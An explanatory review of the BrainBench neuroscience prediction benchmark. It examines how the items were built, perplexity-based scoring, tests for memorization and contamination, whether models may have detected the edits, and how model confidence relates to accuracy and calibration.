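# BrainBench: Brad Love's evidence on memorization, confidence and human-AI teams

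## What BrainBench asks, and how models and neuroscientists scored

BrainBench tests how well people and language models can predict the results of neuroscience studies. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Each test item shows the original abstract of a published study alongside a version altered to report different results. The test-taker has to pick the original, so guessing would score 50% on average.

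Bradley Love, a cognitive scientist who was then a professor at University College London, led the team that built BrainBench. He joined Los Alamos National Laboratory in March 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Bradley Love*. The team posted a preprint in March 2024 and published the paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that November. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) reported that the models beat the neuroscientists by a wide margin. Love's team went on to argue that the models had used patterns across the literature rather than memorized answers, that a model's confidence helped predict its accuracy, and that adding a person to a team of models could still improve the team's performance.

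### How the team made the items

BrainBench items are based on abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, drawn from all five of its sections, which range from cellular and molecular work to behaviour and cognition. To make an item, a writer changes an abstract's results with as few edits as possible to overturn the main finding, and leaves the background and methods alone. For example, the writer may change "decreases" to "increases" or switch the roles of two brain regions. Neuroscientists among the co-authors wrote 200 items, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote another 100. People and GPT-4 then checked the items.

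Altering an abstract without leaving clues is difficult. In its instructions to GPT-4, the team gives an example in which an edit reverses one brain area's effect on another but the next sentence still begins "This decrease", so anyone could solve the item by logic. A writer therefore has to carry each change through the whole abstract, so that the altered version is "empirically wrong, but not logically incoherent". The team also warns against altered results that may be true as well. If the abstract of an imaging study mentions activity in the hippocampus and the edit names the striatum instead, the striatum may also have been active but not reported.

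GPT-4 did not always manage this. The same instructions list its earlier mistakes, including edits that contradicted the abstract's own conclusion and edits that changed only minor findings. Quality control can catch these mistakes, but a subtler clue is harder to exclude. A phrase that one writer inserts into another writer's sentence may read a little less naturally than the original, and that could affect a score based on word probabilities.

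Luo and colleagues call BrainBench "forward-looking". Most scientific benchmarks test knowledge of settled facts, which the team compares to asking for the year of the Gettysburg Address. They compare BrainBench to guessing which of two table tennis players will win the next set, where knowledge helps and luck plays a part. They make a similar point about hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements. Blending many noisy sources is a fault when someone wants an accurate citation, but it may be useful for prediction.

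The journal had already published every result in BrainBench, so the test is forward-looking only if the abstracts were not in the models' training data, which the next section examines. The task is easier than ordinary forecasting because it offers a choice between two complete abstracts, one of which reports the true result. A scientist planning an experiment has no such shortlist, and later forecasting tests have been harder for models.

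### Perplexity and the decision rule

Nobody asked the models which abstract was real. The team gave each model the two versions separately, each after a line telling it that it was a neuroscientist, and measured how surprising the text was to the model. The measure is perplexity. For an abstract X that consists of the tokens x₀, x₁, …, xₜ,

PPL(X) = exp[ −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over the tokens from x₁ to xₜ. The model works from left to right and assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm. If a model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. If it gave every token one tenth, the perplexity would be 10. Lower values mean less surprise.

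The team counts the model as choosing the version with the lower perplexity. In Luo and colleagues' published example, version A (the original) has a perplexity of 1.459 and version B has 2.173, which correspond to typical probabilities per token of about 0.69 and 0.46. The model is therefore counted as choosing A and scores a point. The difference between the two perplexities, 0.714 in this example, is called the perplexity gap. Its sign gives the model's choice, and the team uses its size as a measure of the model's confidence.

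Real items are less clear-cut than this. For Mistral-7B, one of the models in the study, the correct abstracts mostly have perplexities between 5 and 15. The two versions of an abstract share nearly all their words, and the formula averages over the whole text, so changing a few words has little effect on perplexity. Luo and colleagues trace the difference in perplexity token by token through three abstracts, with edits such as swapping "lower" and "higher". In two of the three, it stays below about 0.15.

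The leading version can also change partway through. The team checked which version was ahead just after the first edited token and again at the end of the abstract. The original was ahead at both points in 63% of items and started behind but finished ahead in 20%, which together give Mistral-7B's score of 83%. It lost an early lead in 8% and was behind at both points in 9%. So about a quarter of the correct answers depended on text after the first edit, though in many abstracts that text contains further edits.

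This scoring method requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so the team tested models whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are open to outsiders. They used GPT-4 to write test items but did not test it. Luo and colleagues defend this scoring method by arguing that asking a model for its answer in conversation may give less reliable judgments.

### The scores

The main comparison used 15 models from four families: Galactica, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. They were first released between November 2022 and September 2023, so the scores come from systems several generations behind those of late 2026. On the 200 items that neuroscientists wrote, the models averaged 81.4% and the human experts 63.4%. Every model beat the human average, both overall and in each of the five subfields.

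| Test-taker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neuroscientists, all answers | 63.4% |
| Neuroscientists, answers in the top fifth of self-rated expertise | 66.2% |
| 15 language models, average | 81.4% |
| GPT-2 (124 million weights), trained only on neuroscience | 63% |
| GPT-2 large (774 million), trained only on neuroscience | 72% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion), base model | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion) | 82.5% |
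| Mistral-7B (7 billion), base model | 83% |
| BrainGPT (Mistral-7B with extra neuroscience training) | 86% |

Results were similar on the items that GPT-4 wrote, although Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* that the gap between people and models was smaller.

Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as models ten or more times larger, but most models smaller than that scored lower. The exception is Phi-3, which Microsoft released in April 2024. Luo and colleagues attribute its score to the quality of its training data.

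Six of the models came in both a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat version, trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions. The chat versions scored roughly 2 to 4 percentage points lower. The team suspects that conversational training hinders scientific inference. But training on dialogue also shifts a model's predictions towards dialogue, and perplexity depends on how well the model predicts the wording of a journal abstract. A chat model might therefore score lower even if it has lost no information about neuroscience.

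Extra training in neuroscience raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 83% to 86%. To build this version, called BrainGPT, the team trained the model on 1.3 billion tokens of text published in 100 journals between 2002 and 2022. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a smaller set of added weights, in this case about 8% of the model's size.

That is six more correct answers out of 200. Luo and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their statistical test compares the perplexity of the correct abstracts before and after the extra training. It shows that the model became better at predicting neuroscience prose, as one would expect after a billion tokens of it, but not that it became better at telling true results from false ones. The 3-point gain may well be real, but it is too small to be reliable on 200 items.

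The models' 18-point lead over the neuroscientists is far too large for sampling error in the human average to explain, since that error is roughly 3 points either way for the number of answers collected. The team's confidence interval for the lead, 17 to 20 points, appears to leave out that error and reflect only the variation among the 15 models.

In Times Higher Education's *AI better at predicting scientific results than humans* (2024), Love suggested, based on the BrainBench results, that "a great deal of science is not truly novel" and follows patterns already in the literature. That inference is reasonable if the models did rely on such patterns, and it would also help explain why such old, small models did so well.

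### Who the neuroscientists were

The human score came from an online study. The team recruited 202 people through social media and an email newsletter, then excluded 31 who failed attention checks, never gave a confidence or expertise rating, or admitted to cheating. The remaining 171 had an average of 10.1 years' experience in neuroscience. About four in ten were students, mostly doctoral, and a quarter were faculty or academic staff.

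Each participant judged nine items, six created by neuroscientists and three by GPT-4. A program drew the items at random from all of neuroscience, favouring those that fewer people had seen. After each choice, participants used sliders to rate their confidence and their expertise on that item, and said whether they had seen the study before. The team dropped answers from people who recognized the study and answers that took less than five seconds. That left 1,011 judgments on the 200 items, about five each.

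Random assignment may have put specialists at a disadvantage, since someone who studies human memory may know little about the molecular biology of a synapse. To test this, the team kept only the answers in the top fifth of self-rated expertise for the item, and accuracy rose to 66.2%. That subset holds only about 200 judgments, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 60% to 73%, but even 73% is well short of the models' 81.4%. If mismatched fields were the main reason for the human score, the filter should have closed much more of the gap.

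The filter is weaker than it sounds. The team selected answers by how expert people said they were, not by how well they did, although The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* described the group as the highest-performing experts. The threshold was also low, since the top fifth begins at around 50 out of 100 in the distributions that Luo and colleagues plot. Many of these "experts" therefore placed themselves only halfway up the scale, and some may have known the general area without knowing the particular question. Few of the 171 participants can have seen an abstract from their own narrow line of work among their nine items, and the team discarded any answer where the participant recognized the study. That rule is fair, because recognizing a paper isn't predicting its result. It also can't have removed many answers, since 171 people with six items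 each would give at most 1,026 judgments.

The conditions of the test probably matter more. The study excluded participants who admitted to consulting outside sources, so the neuroscientists worked from memory. A researcher who wanted to predict an experiment would normally spend an afternoon with the relevant papers. The models didn't look anything up either, but they had been trained on far more of the literature than any person could read. Because both sides followed the same rules, the test fairly compares the knowledge each side brought to it, but it doesn't measure how well neuroscientists predict when they work as they usually do.

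It is also unclear how motivated the participants were. Luo and colleagues list participant compensation as "not applicable", so it seems that no money depended on a careful answer. They also did not preregister the study. The human score of 63.4% is the accuracy of individual judgments. If five people with that accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 74% of the time, though items that are hard for everyone would lower that figure.

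None of these objections makes it likely that the neuroscientists were as good as the models at this task, but they do limit which experts the result applies to. The data support a claim about individual neuroscientists working from memory on abstracts from across their discipline. BrainBench did not measure how well specialists on the exact question would do if they could consult the journals and had time to read.

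## Did the models remember the answers or work them out?

A model that trained on one of the BrainBench abstracts may assign a higher probability to the original wording than to an edited version, and so answer correctly from memory. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data contamination. Luo and colleagues ran several checks for it and concluded that the items were new to the models. The training dates and a small model that the team trained itself are much stronger evidence than the statistical test to which the paper gives the most space.

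Even if the models did not remember the answers, they might have chosen by using patterns in neuroscience, as the team believes, or by detecting that someone had edited the text.

### The zlib–perplexity ratio

The statistical test compares two measures of the same passage X:

ratio = ZLIB(X) / PPL(X)

The numerator measures how much information is left after zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, has removed the repetition. It does not depend on any model's training. The denominator is the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text poorly. Unusual wording compresses poorly, and it should also produce high perplexity in a model that wasn't trained on it. If a passage compresses poorly but the model predicts it well, the ratio is high, and the passage was probably in the model's training data.

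For comparison, the team used the Gettysburg Address, which probably appears many times in the models' training data and whose old-fashioned English should compress poorly. The speech showed signs of memorization in the three largest models the team examined, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

The team also tried the ratio on text that it knew was or wasn't in a model's training data. Galactica's training data, for example, included preprints (papers that researchers post online before a journal publishes them) from the biology server bioRxiv for the second half of 2021 but not for the second half of 2023. A good test would give the two groups different ratios, but their ratios overlapped heavily. The ratio therefore missed articles that were in the training data, so its failure to flag BrainBench is weak evidence that the models hadn't memorized it.

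Luo and colleagues offer a different explanation for the overlap, as a hypothesis for future study. They suspect that a model stores an article it is trained on only once as a general pattern, much as people store experience in mental schemas. The overlap fits that idea, but it would fit equally well if the test were too insensitive to detect weak memorization.

Other research supports the explanation that the test is too blunt. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five ways of telling whether a passage was in a model's training data. They scored each by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training passage above a random outside passage, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On biomedical articles from PubMed Central, a zlib test scored between 0.500 and 0.506 for models with 70 million to 12 billion weights.

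Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Developers usually train on a huge collection of text about once, which leaves little trace of any one document. Documents also share a lot of wording. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in PubMed Central articles outside the training data also appeared somewhere in that data. They add that these tests look better than they are when the outside passages come from a later period, because the language has shifted. The BrainBench team's test had this advantage because it compared preprints from 2021 and 2023, but the ratio still did not separate them.

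Stronger tests do find that a single exposure to a passage leaves a weak trace in a model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 small models on different subsets of the same text to compare models trained on a passage with models that were not. When a model went through its training data once, AUC stayed below 0.7. For one model, AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when it was trained on each passage twice.

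The two versions of a BrainBench abstract are nearly identical, so even a weak trace of the original could decide an item by making a model slightly prefer the original wording. One of the five tests that Duan and colleagues tried comes close to measuring this preference. It compares how well a model predicts a passage with how well it predicts slightly altered copies. If seeing a passage once in training gave the original wording a clear edge, the test would pick out training passages. On PubMed Central it scored between 0.485 and 0.497, no better than guessing. This is better evidence for the BrainBench team's conclusion than the team's own ratio, but the largest BrainBench model had 180 billion weights, fifteen times as many as the largest model that Duan and colleagues tested.

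It is easier to test whether a model trained on a whole collection than on one document, because many faint signals add up. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes this point in a review of earlier work, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, supports it. The natural way to apply this to BrainBench would be to build the same kind of item from abstracts that the models certainly trained on. If they scored no higher on those than on the 2023 abstracts, memory would be adding little to their scores.

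### Training dates and preprints

The simplest check is to compare publication dates with training cutoffs. The *Journal of Neuroscience* published the BrainBench abstracts in 2023, and Luo and colleagues list when each model family's training data ends.

| Model family | Training data ends | First release |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica | July 2022 | November 2022 |
| Llama 2 | September 2022 | July 2023 |
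| Falcon | December 2022 | May 2023 |
| Mistral | Unknown | September 2023 |

Three of the four model families therefore finished training too early for their data to include the published abstracts. Galactica was already public before the first of them appeared. The timing is less certain for Mistral and for BrainGPT, which the team built on Mistral. But Mistral-7B scored 83%, close to the average for all 15 models, so there is no sign that it gained from later training data.

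The publication dates don't rule out the possibility that the models saw earlier versions of the papers. Neuroscientists often post a preprint months before a journal publishes the paper, and the preprint's abstract usually reports the same main result. A paper published in March 2023 could have been on bioRxiv by the middle of 2022, early enough to be in the training data of any of these models.

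To test for memorization, Luo and colleagues checked whether the models did better on items from early 2023, which are more likely to have had a preprint in the training data. They correlated each item's publication date with its difficulty, measured by the perplexity gap. The correlations were .00 for Falcon-180B, −.03 for Llama-2-70B and .03 for Galactica-120B. With 200 items, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±.14, so the test rules out a strong trend but not a mild one.

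Preprints might produce only a mild trend. Peer review can take a year or more, so a paper from October 2023 might also have had a preprint before a model's cutoff. If early and late items were almost equally exposed, the correlation would be near zero however much the exposure helped. It would be more informative to compare the items whose preprints were posted before a model's cutoff with the rest.

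### A model that could not have seen the answers

The team's best check avoids the problem by controlling the training data. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model design that OpenAI introduced in 2019, from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of journal text from 2002 to 2022. The team also used this text for BrainGPT. It contained about 333,000 abstracts and 123,000 full articles, but no preprints or BrainBench items.

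The smallest version scored 63%, the same as the neuroscientists, and the largest scored 72%. On 200 items, both scores are too far above 50% to be luck, and neither model can have remembered the answers.

The smallest model did worse with GPT-2's standard tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, than with one the team built from the neuroscience articles. The new tokenizer kept more technical terms whole. GPT-4 classified about 25% of its vocabulary as terms common in neuroscience, against 12% for the standard one. The team also gave extra training on neuroscience to the original GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages, and that version scored 63.5%.

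This experiment shows that a model can do well on BrainBench without contamination, but not where the larger models' 81% came from, because they trained on other data. They scored about nine points higher than the best GPT-2, and contamination could in principle explain some of that gap. Model size and broader training are more likely causes, since GPT-2's own score rose by nine points as the model grew, and the larger models trained on far more text. Llama 2 trained on about two trillion tokens, some 1,500 times as many as GPT-2 did here.

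The GPT-2 result and the training dates together make it unlikely that memory explains most of the models' success. A few items with early preprints may still have raised the scores slightly.

### Evidence that the models used the whole abstract

Luo and colleagues argue that, besides not relying on memorization, the models combined the background, methods and results of each abstract, which the researchers call integration. To test this, they gave the models only a single sentence containing an altered result, in its original and edited forms, and scored the choice as before. If an abstract had several altered sentences, they averaged the accuracy across them. The models did much worse than on full abstracts. GPT-2 also did worse when Luo, Sun and Love repeated the test on it.

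In a second experiment, the team swapped random sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield into both versions of each item, which kept the amount of text similar but made it less relevant. Luo and colleagues report that accuracy fell clearly below the score for intact abstracts but stayed above the score for lone sentences. General neuroscience text around the result helped somewhat, though less than the study's own text.

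The lone-sentence test has a weakness, though. When an abstract has three altered sentences, the full score combines a model's judgments of all three. A model that was right about each sentence 65% of the time, independently, and never used the methods would still be right about 72% of the time by going with the majority. Some of the drop may therefore come from judging one edit at a time. A cleaner experiment would keep all the altered sentences together and remove only the background and methods.

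The team also points to the 20% of items in which Mistral-7B switched to the original abstract after the first edit. These late switches don't show that the model connected methods to results, because abstracts normally describe the methods first, and a model that reads from left to right has already processed them when it reaches the first edit.

At the first edit, the original already had the better score in 71% of items, including those where it later lost the lead. The two versions were identical up to the changed word, so the model had only the earlier text to go on. This is consistent with the model using the background and methods to predict the result. But some of the 71% may come from simpler patterns, such as papers reporting increases more often than decreases.

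### Models that read backwards

In another experiment, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained GPT-2 models on the same neuroscience articles with every character in reverse order, then tested them on BrainBench items reversed in the same way. The backward models predicted the text less well overall than forward models did, but chose the right abstract about as often. Their scores were slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the largest backward model beat the human experts.

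Love and colleagues later corrected flaws in this comparison. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the first study left out the special token that marks the start of a text and used different tokenizers for the two directions, so the forward and backward models were not assigning probabilities to quite the same sequences. They trained 27 models with these problems fixed and again found no significant difference between forward and backward models on BrainBench. Their results overturned one earlier finding, that backward models agree less than forward ones with people about which items are hard.

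There is a mathematical reason to expect similar scores. The probability of a whole passage is the same whichever end one starts from:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = ∏ P(xᵢ | xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

The first product multiplies the probabilities of each token given those before it, and the second does the same given those after it. Perplexity depends only on the probability of the whole text, so perfect forward and backward models would give each abstract the same perplexity and make the same choices. Real models came close, with a correlation above 0.99 between forward and backward perplexities.

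The team takes the backward models as evidence that these systems can learn patterns from almost any structured input, whether or not it resembles human language. That seems right, but it doesn't show which patterns matter for BrainBench. The equation applies equally to a scientific regularity and a clumsy edit, so a backward model could use either.

### Could the models have spotted the edits?

If the edits left traces in the wording, a model that simply selects the more natural, consistent text would tend to choose the original, even without any information about the result. The training dates and the GPT-2 experiment don't rule this out, because the clue would be in the test.

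Models may well respond to oddities too faint for a human checker to notice. Duan and colleagues found that small edits have a large effect on the kind of measure that BrainBench uses. When they changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in training passages, the edited passages often scored as even less familiar on membership tests than passages outside the training data.

The context experiments cannot show whether the models understood neuroscience or detected contradictions in the edited abstracts. The models did worse when they were given less of the abstract, but removing context also removes anything that an edit might contradict. The word "increased" in a lone sentence cannot contradict a conclusion that has been left out. Swapping in sentences from other studies makes both versions incoherent, which hides any inconsistency that the edit caused. A model that detects contradictions would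 therefore do worse in both experiments, and so would a model that understands neuroscience.

The 71% at the first changed word is more helpful, because a contradiction with a later sentence cannot have influenced the model at that point. Later inconsistencies are therefore not the main explanation for Mistral-7B's score, though an awkward word choice could still be part of it. The original GPT-2 needed extra training on neuroscience to match the human experts, so fluency in English was apparently not enough. But that training would also have taught the model how neuroscientists usually phrase things.

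A fairly simple control would help settle this. Editors could reword the same parts of each abstract without changing the findings, and the team could measure how often models prefer the original. If the models chose it about half the time, editing would leave no useful clue. If they chose it 70% of the time, much of the BrainBench score would need another explanation. Rewriting both versions of every item from scratch would be a stricter test. Without such a control, BrainBench supports the claim that models pick up patterns in neuroscience, but it doesn't show how much of the 81% those patterns explain.

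### Forecasts without an edited abstract

Later tests avoid the editing problem by asking about new experiments directly. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about studies in physics, chemistry and biology, including some neuroscience. All the studies came out after 31 March 2025, which the team says is later than the models' training data. Each question describes an experiment and asks for its outcome. About 40% are multiple choice with three or four options, and the rest ask for a number or a written prediction. The models could not search the web.

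The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%. Experts answering questions in their own subfields scored about 20%. Random guesses on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn roughly 10% to 13% overall, so neither group did much better than guessing. Giving the models background facts that experts had selected raised their accuracy by only about 3 points. Newer models may do better, but these were already far more capable than the ones tested on BrainBench.

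The two tests differ in too many ways for SciPredict to refute BrainBench. Predicting a number is much harder than choosing between a result and its opposite, and Sehwag and colleagues asked the models for answers in words instead of measuring perplexity. They also matched experts to questions more closely than the BrainBench team did, which may be one reason the models' large lead disappeared. But SciPredict does show that a high score on BrainBench is a poor guide to how well a model can forecast an experiment without being given the right answer as an option.

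Other work suggests that perplexity carries information about science even in unaltered text. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) measured the perplexity of about 1.78 million abstracts published after the models' training cutoffs. Reviewers of the high-perplexity papers more often used words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps" and "maybe". Neither memorization nor editing can explain that link. Still, an abstract may have high perplexity because of its topic or vocabulary, so this is indirect evidence that models can anticipate results.

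### Is science that predictable?

Love suggested that much of science follows existing patterns, and in Lab News' *LLMs’ neuroscience predictions leave the experts trailing* he wondered whether scientists were being innovative and exploratory enough.

The GPT-2 experiment gives the suggestion some support. A small model trained only on older neuroscience papers picked the right result in 72% of new ones, so the older papers, or at least their way of writing, must have contained useful clues. If models were also detecting edits, the scores would overstate how predictable the field is.

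Research can be original even when its results are predictable. Every BrainBench item supplies the study's question and methods, which often contain the new idea. Researchers may invent a better way to record from neurons and then find roughly what their colleagues expected. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* examines eight abstracts word by word. The methods were especially hard for the model to predict in five of them, and the findings in three.

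## Were the models more often right when they were more confident?

On BrainBench, the models were more often right when they were more confident, as measured by a larger perplexity gap. Luo and colleagues call them "calibrated" for this reason. They did not test for calibration in the usual, stricter sense, which requires that a forecaster who says 80% be right 80% of the time.

### From perplexity gaps to a line

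The team measured a model's confidence by the size of its perplexity gap. They ranked the 200 items by that gap, split the ranking into 20 bins of ten items, and calculated the model's accuracy in each bin. Then they fitted a straight line to accuracy by bin number. If the line rises, the model was right more often when it was more confident.

With only ten items in a bin, a model whose true accuracy there is 80% could easily score 70% or 90% by luck, because the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. The fitted line is steadier because it uses all 200 items. With that much noise in each bin, the line's rise from the first bin to the last has a standard error of about 9 points, so a climb from 65% to 95% would stand out clearly, but a climb of 10 points would not.

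Accuracy rose with confidence for all 15 models and for the neuroscientists. But the 15 model results are not independent evidence, because every model was tested on the same items, and the same items tended to be hard for all of them, with an average correlation of 0.75 between models.

Almost any model that beats chance should also produce a rising line. Count each gap as positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong, and suppose that these values follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model is right on an item with a gap of size g is then

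P(right | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μg/σ²))

This is 50% when the gap is zero, and it rises with g whenever μ is positive. The BrainBench result is still informative, because the gaps might not have behaved this way. An abstract with many altered words can produce a large gap in either direction. If gap size had depended mainly on the amount of editing, a large gap would have been a poor guide to accuracy.

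### What the logistic fits add

The team also used logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of a right answer from the confidence score itself:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × confidence

A positive b means accuracy rises with confidence. Luo and colleagues found a b of 1.43 for Llama-2-7B and 2.30 for the chat version of Llama-2-70B. The other models had values from 1.39 to 2.50, and the human experts had a b of 0.01.

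The coefficient gives the change per unit of confidence, and the models and experts used different units, so a coefficient hundreds of times larger doesn't mean the models' confidence was hundreds of times more informative. The experts' confidence slider ran from 1 to 100, so 0.01 per point adds up to about 1 over the whole slider. Together with the experts' intercept a of 0.02, that implies an accuracy of about 51% at the bottom of the slider and 73% at the top. Because b is rounded, its true value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, which would put the top figure between 63% and 82%.

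For the models, the unit is based on the perplexity gap, but it is unclear how large a gap counts as one unit. The intercept for Llama-2-7B is 1.32, which implies 79% accuracy at a gap of zero, where a model has no preference and should be right half the time. The team may have rescaled the gaps so that zero stands for a typical gap, or the curve may fit small gaps badly. Comparing the models' coefficients is also risky without knowing the scale, because a model with larger gaps overall could get a smaller coefficient for the same ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

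The link is weaker in the GPT-2 models that Luo and colleagues trained from scratch on neuroscience. They found a b of 0.04 for the model with 124 million weights, 0.60 for the one with 355 million and 0.87 for the one with 774 million. The smallest model matched the experts' accuracy, but its confidence hardly helped to identify its correct answers. The p-value reported for that model, .049, corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .10. The team claims a significant link only for the two larger models.

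These tests all have four degrees of freedom, which suggests that each was computed from five fits. If those fits used overlapping parts of the same 200 items, as is common in cross-validation, the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply.

The rise with size doesn't necessarily mean that larger models judge their own answers better. The largest GPT-2 also answered more items correctly, and in the formula above a higher μ makes accuracy rise faster with the gap. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) warns that such comparisons have to take ability at the task into account, which the logistic coefficient doesn't do. Psychologists do this with meta-d′, which expresses how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in the same units as task performance.

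### Two meanings of calibration

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish metacognitive calibration from metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration, in the strict sense, means that confidence matches the share of correct answers. Researchers often measure it by expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A score of zero is perfect. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure is AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

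A forecaster can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose two forecasters each answer 100 questions and get 75 right.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 99% on 50 questions, 90% on the other 50 | 75% on all 100 |
| Right answers | 45 of the first 50, 30 of the other 50 | 75 of 100 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.195 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.50 |

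Forecaster A is overconfident, but the answers A gives with 99% confidence are right more often than A's other answers. Forecaster B is perfectly calibrated, but B's confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. BrainBench shows that the models, like A, are right more often when they are more confident. It doesn't show whether they are calibrated in the strict sense, because a perplexity gap of 0.15 isn't a probability and can't be compared with a success rate.

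A laboratory that has time to check only 20 of 100 predictions, and wants to start with the least certain, only needs to sort them by confidence. A laboratory that is thinking of skipping an experiment because the result seems certain needs an accurate probability, since 95% and 75% may call for different decisions. A team that weights its members' answers by confidence needs to put everyone's confidence on a common scale.

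With past answers to learn from, we can turn good sorting into good calibration. Someone who has watched forecaster A can read "99%" as 90% and "90%" as 60%. A logistic fit could similarly convert perplexity gaps into probabilities, which the team could then check on new items. The conversion might fail on a different kind of question, and no conversion would help with forecaster B.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was much like forecaster A when predicting which mathematics problems it could solve. The researchers had the model choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. They then removed problems that were badly stated or already had solutions, which left 87. The model's average stated probability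 was 62%, but it resolved only nine of them, or 10%.

Its probabilities were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems. It resolved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The AUC was 0.71, but with only nine successes its standard error is about 0.1. The evidence that it was overconfident is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it could rank the problems.

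### Does perplexity measure belief?

The perplexity gap is an imperfect measure of how strongly a model believes a finding, because the same relative preference produces a larger gap when the abstract is harder to predict. If an edit lowers the average log probability per token by 0.01, the gap is about 0.05 for an abstract with a perplexity of 5 and about 0.15 for one with a perplexity of 15.

One could instead compare the probabilities of the two whole passages. If a 300-token abstract has a perplexity of 10 and the altered version has 10.15, the model assigns the original about 87 times the probability, which would be 99% confidence if read as a belief. If gaps of this size are common, Mistral-7B would be badly overconfident by this measure, since it was right on only 83% of items.

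Probabilities that represent beliefs should at least be consistent with one another. In 2025, Luo and colleagues proved that the equality between forward and backward perplexity extends to any fixed token order.

Real models did not meet this standard. The team trained some GPT-2 models on text with the tokens in a fixed scrambled order, and these had much higher perplexities than the forward models. The correlation between the two was 0.89 for the smallest models and 0.96 for the largest. The forward models also had slightly lower perplexities than the backward ones, and the difference grew with model size. The team traced the discrepancies to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. In forward and backward models, attention gave more weight to the nearest and most distant tokens.

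The study shows that perplexity depends on how a model was trained to read as well as on what the text contains. It compares separately trained models, so it doesn't show that any single model is inconsistent. The effect of training matters more for BrainBench than the near-perfect agreement between forward and backward models suggests. Perplexities vary widely from one passage to another, so two models can agree on them almost perfectly and still disagree about the much smaller gap between two versions of one abstract. The team found an average correlation of 0.74 between forward and backward models on the BrainBench gaps.

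It is therefore safer to treat a single gap as noisy evidence than as a settled belief. Even a perfectly consistent model could give inaccurate probabilities.

### Reading probabilities or asking for them

Luo and colleagues trust perplexity more than a chat model's stated judgment, so they urge scientists to use models that are as open as possible.

Steyvers and Peters report that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states in words. Stated confidence can't separate them well if it hardly varies, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

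The models may contain better information about their own accuracy than they express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity, but their stated confidence followed another, almost unrelated signal. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

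The case for token probabilities is weaker when it comes to strict calibration. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work from 2023 in which the stated confidence of models trained this way could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though it was still too high.

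The main limitation of the BrainBench method is that it doesn't work when a provider withholds token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this often happens with commercial models. BrainBench is especially demanding because it needs the probability of every token in a passage that the researcher supplies, not just of the tokens that the model writes. Without those probabilities, researchers can ask the model how confident it is, or repeat the question and see how often the answers agree.

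### How well stated confidence works in recent models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that one could know only from direct access to a particular place or event. One human volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and a minute for each.

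| Test-taker | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
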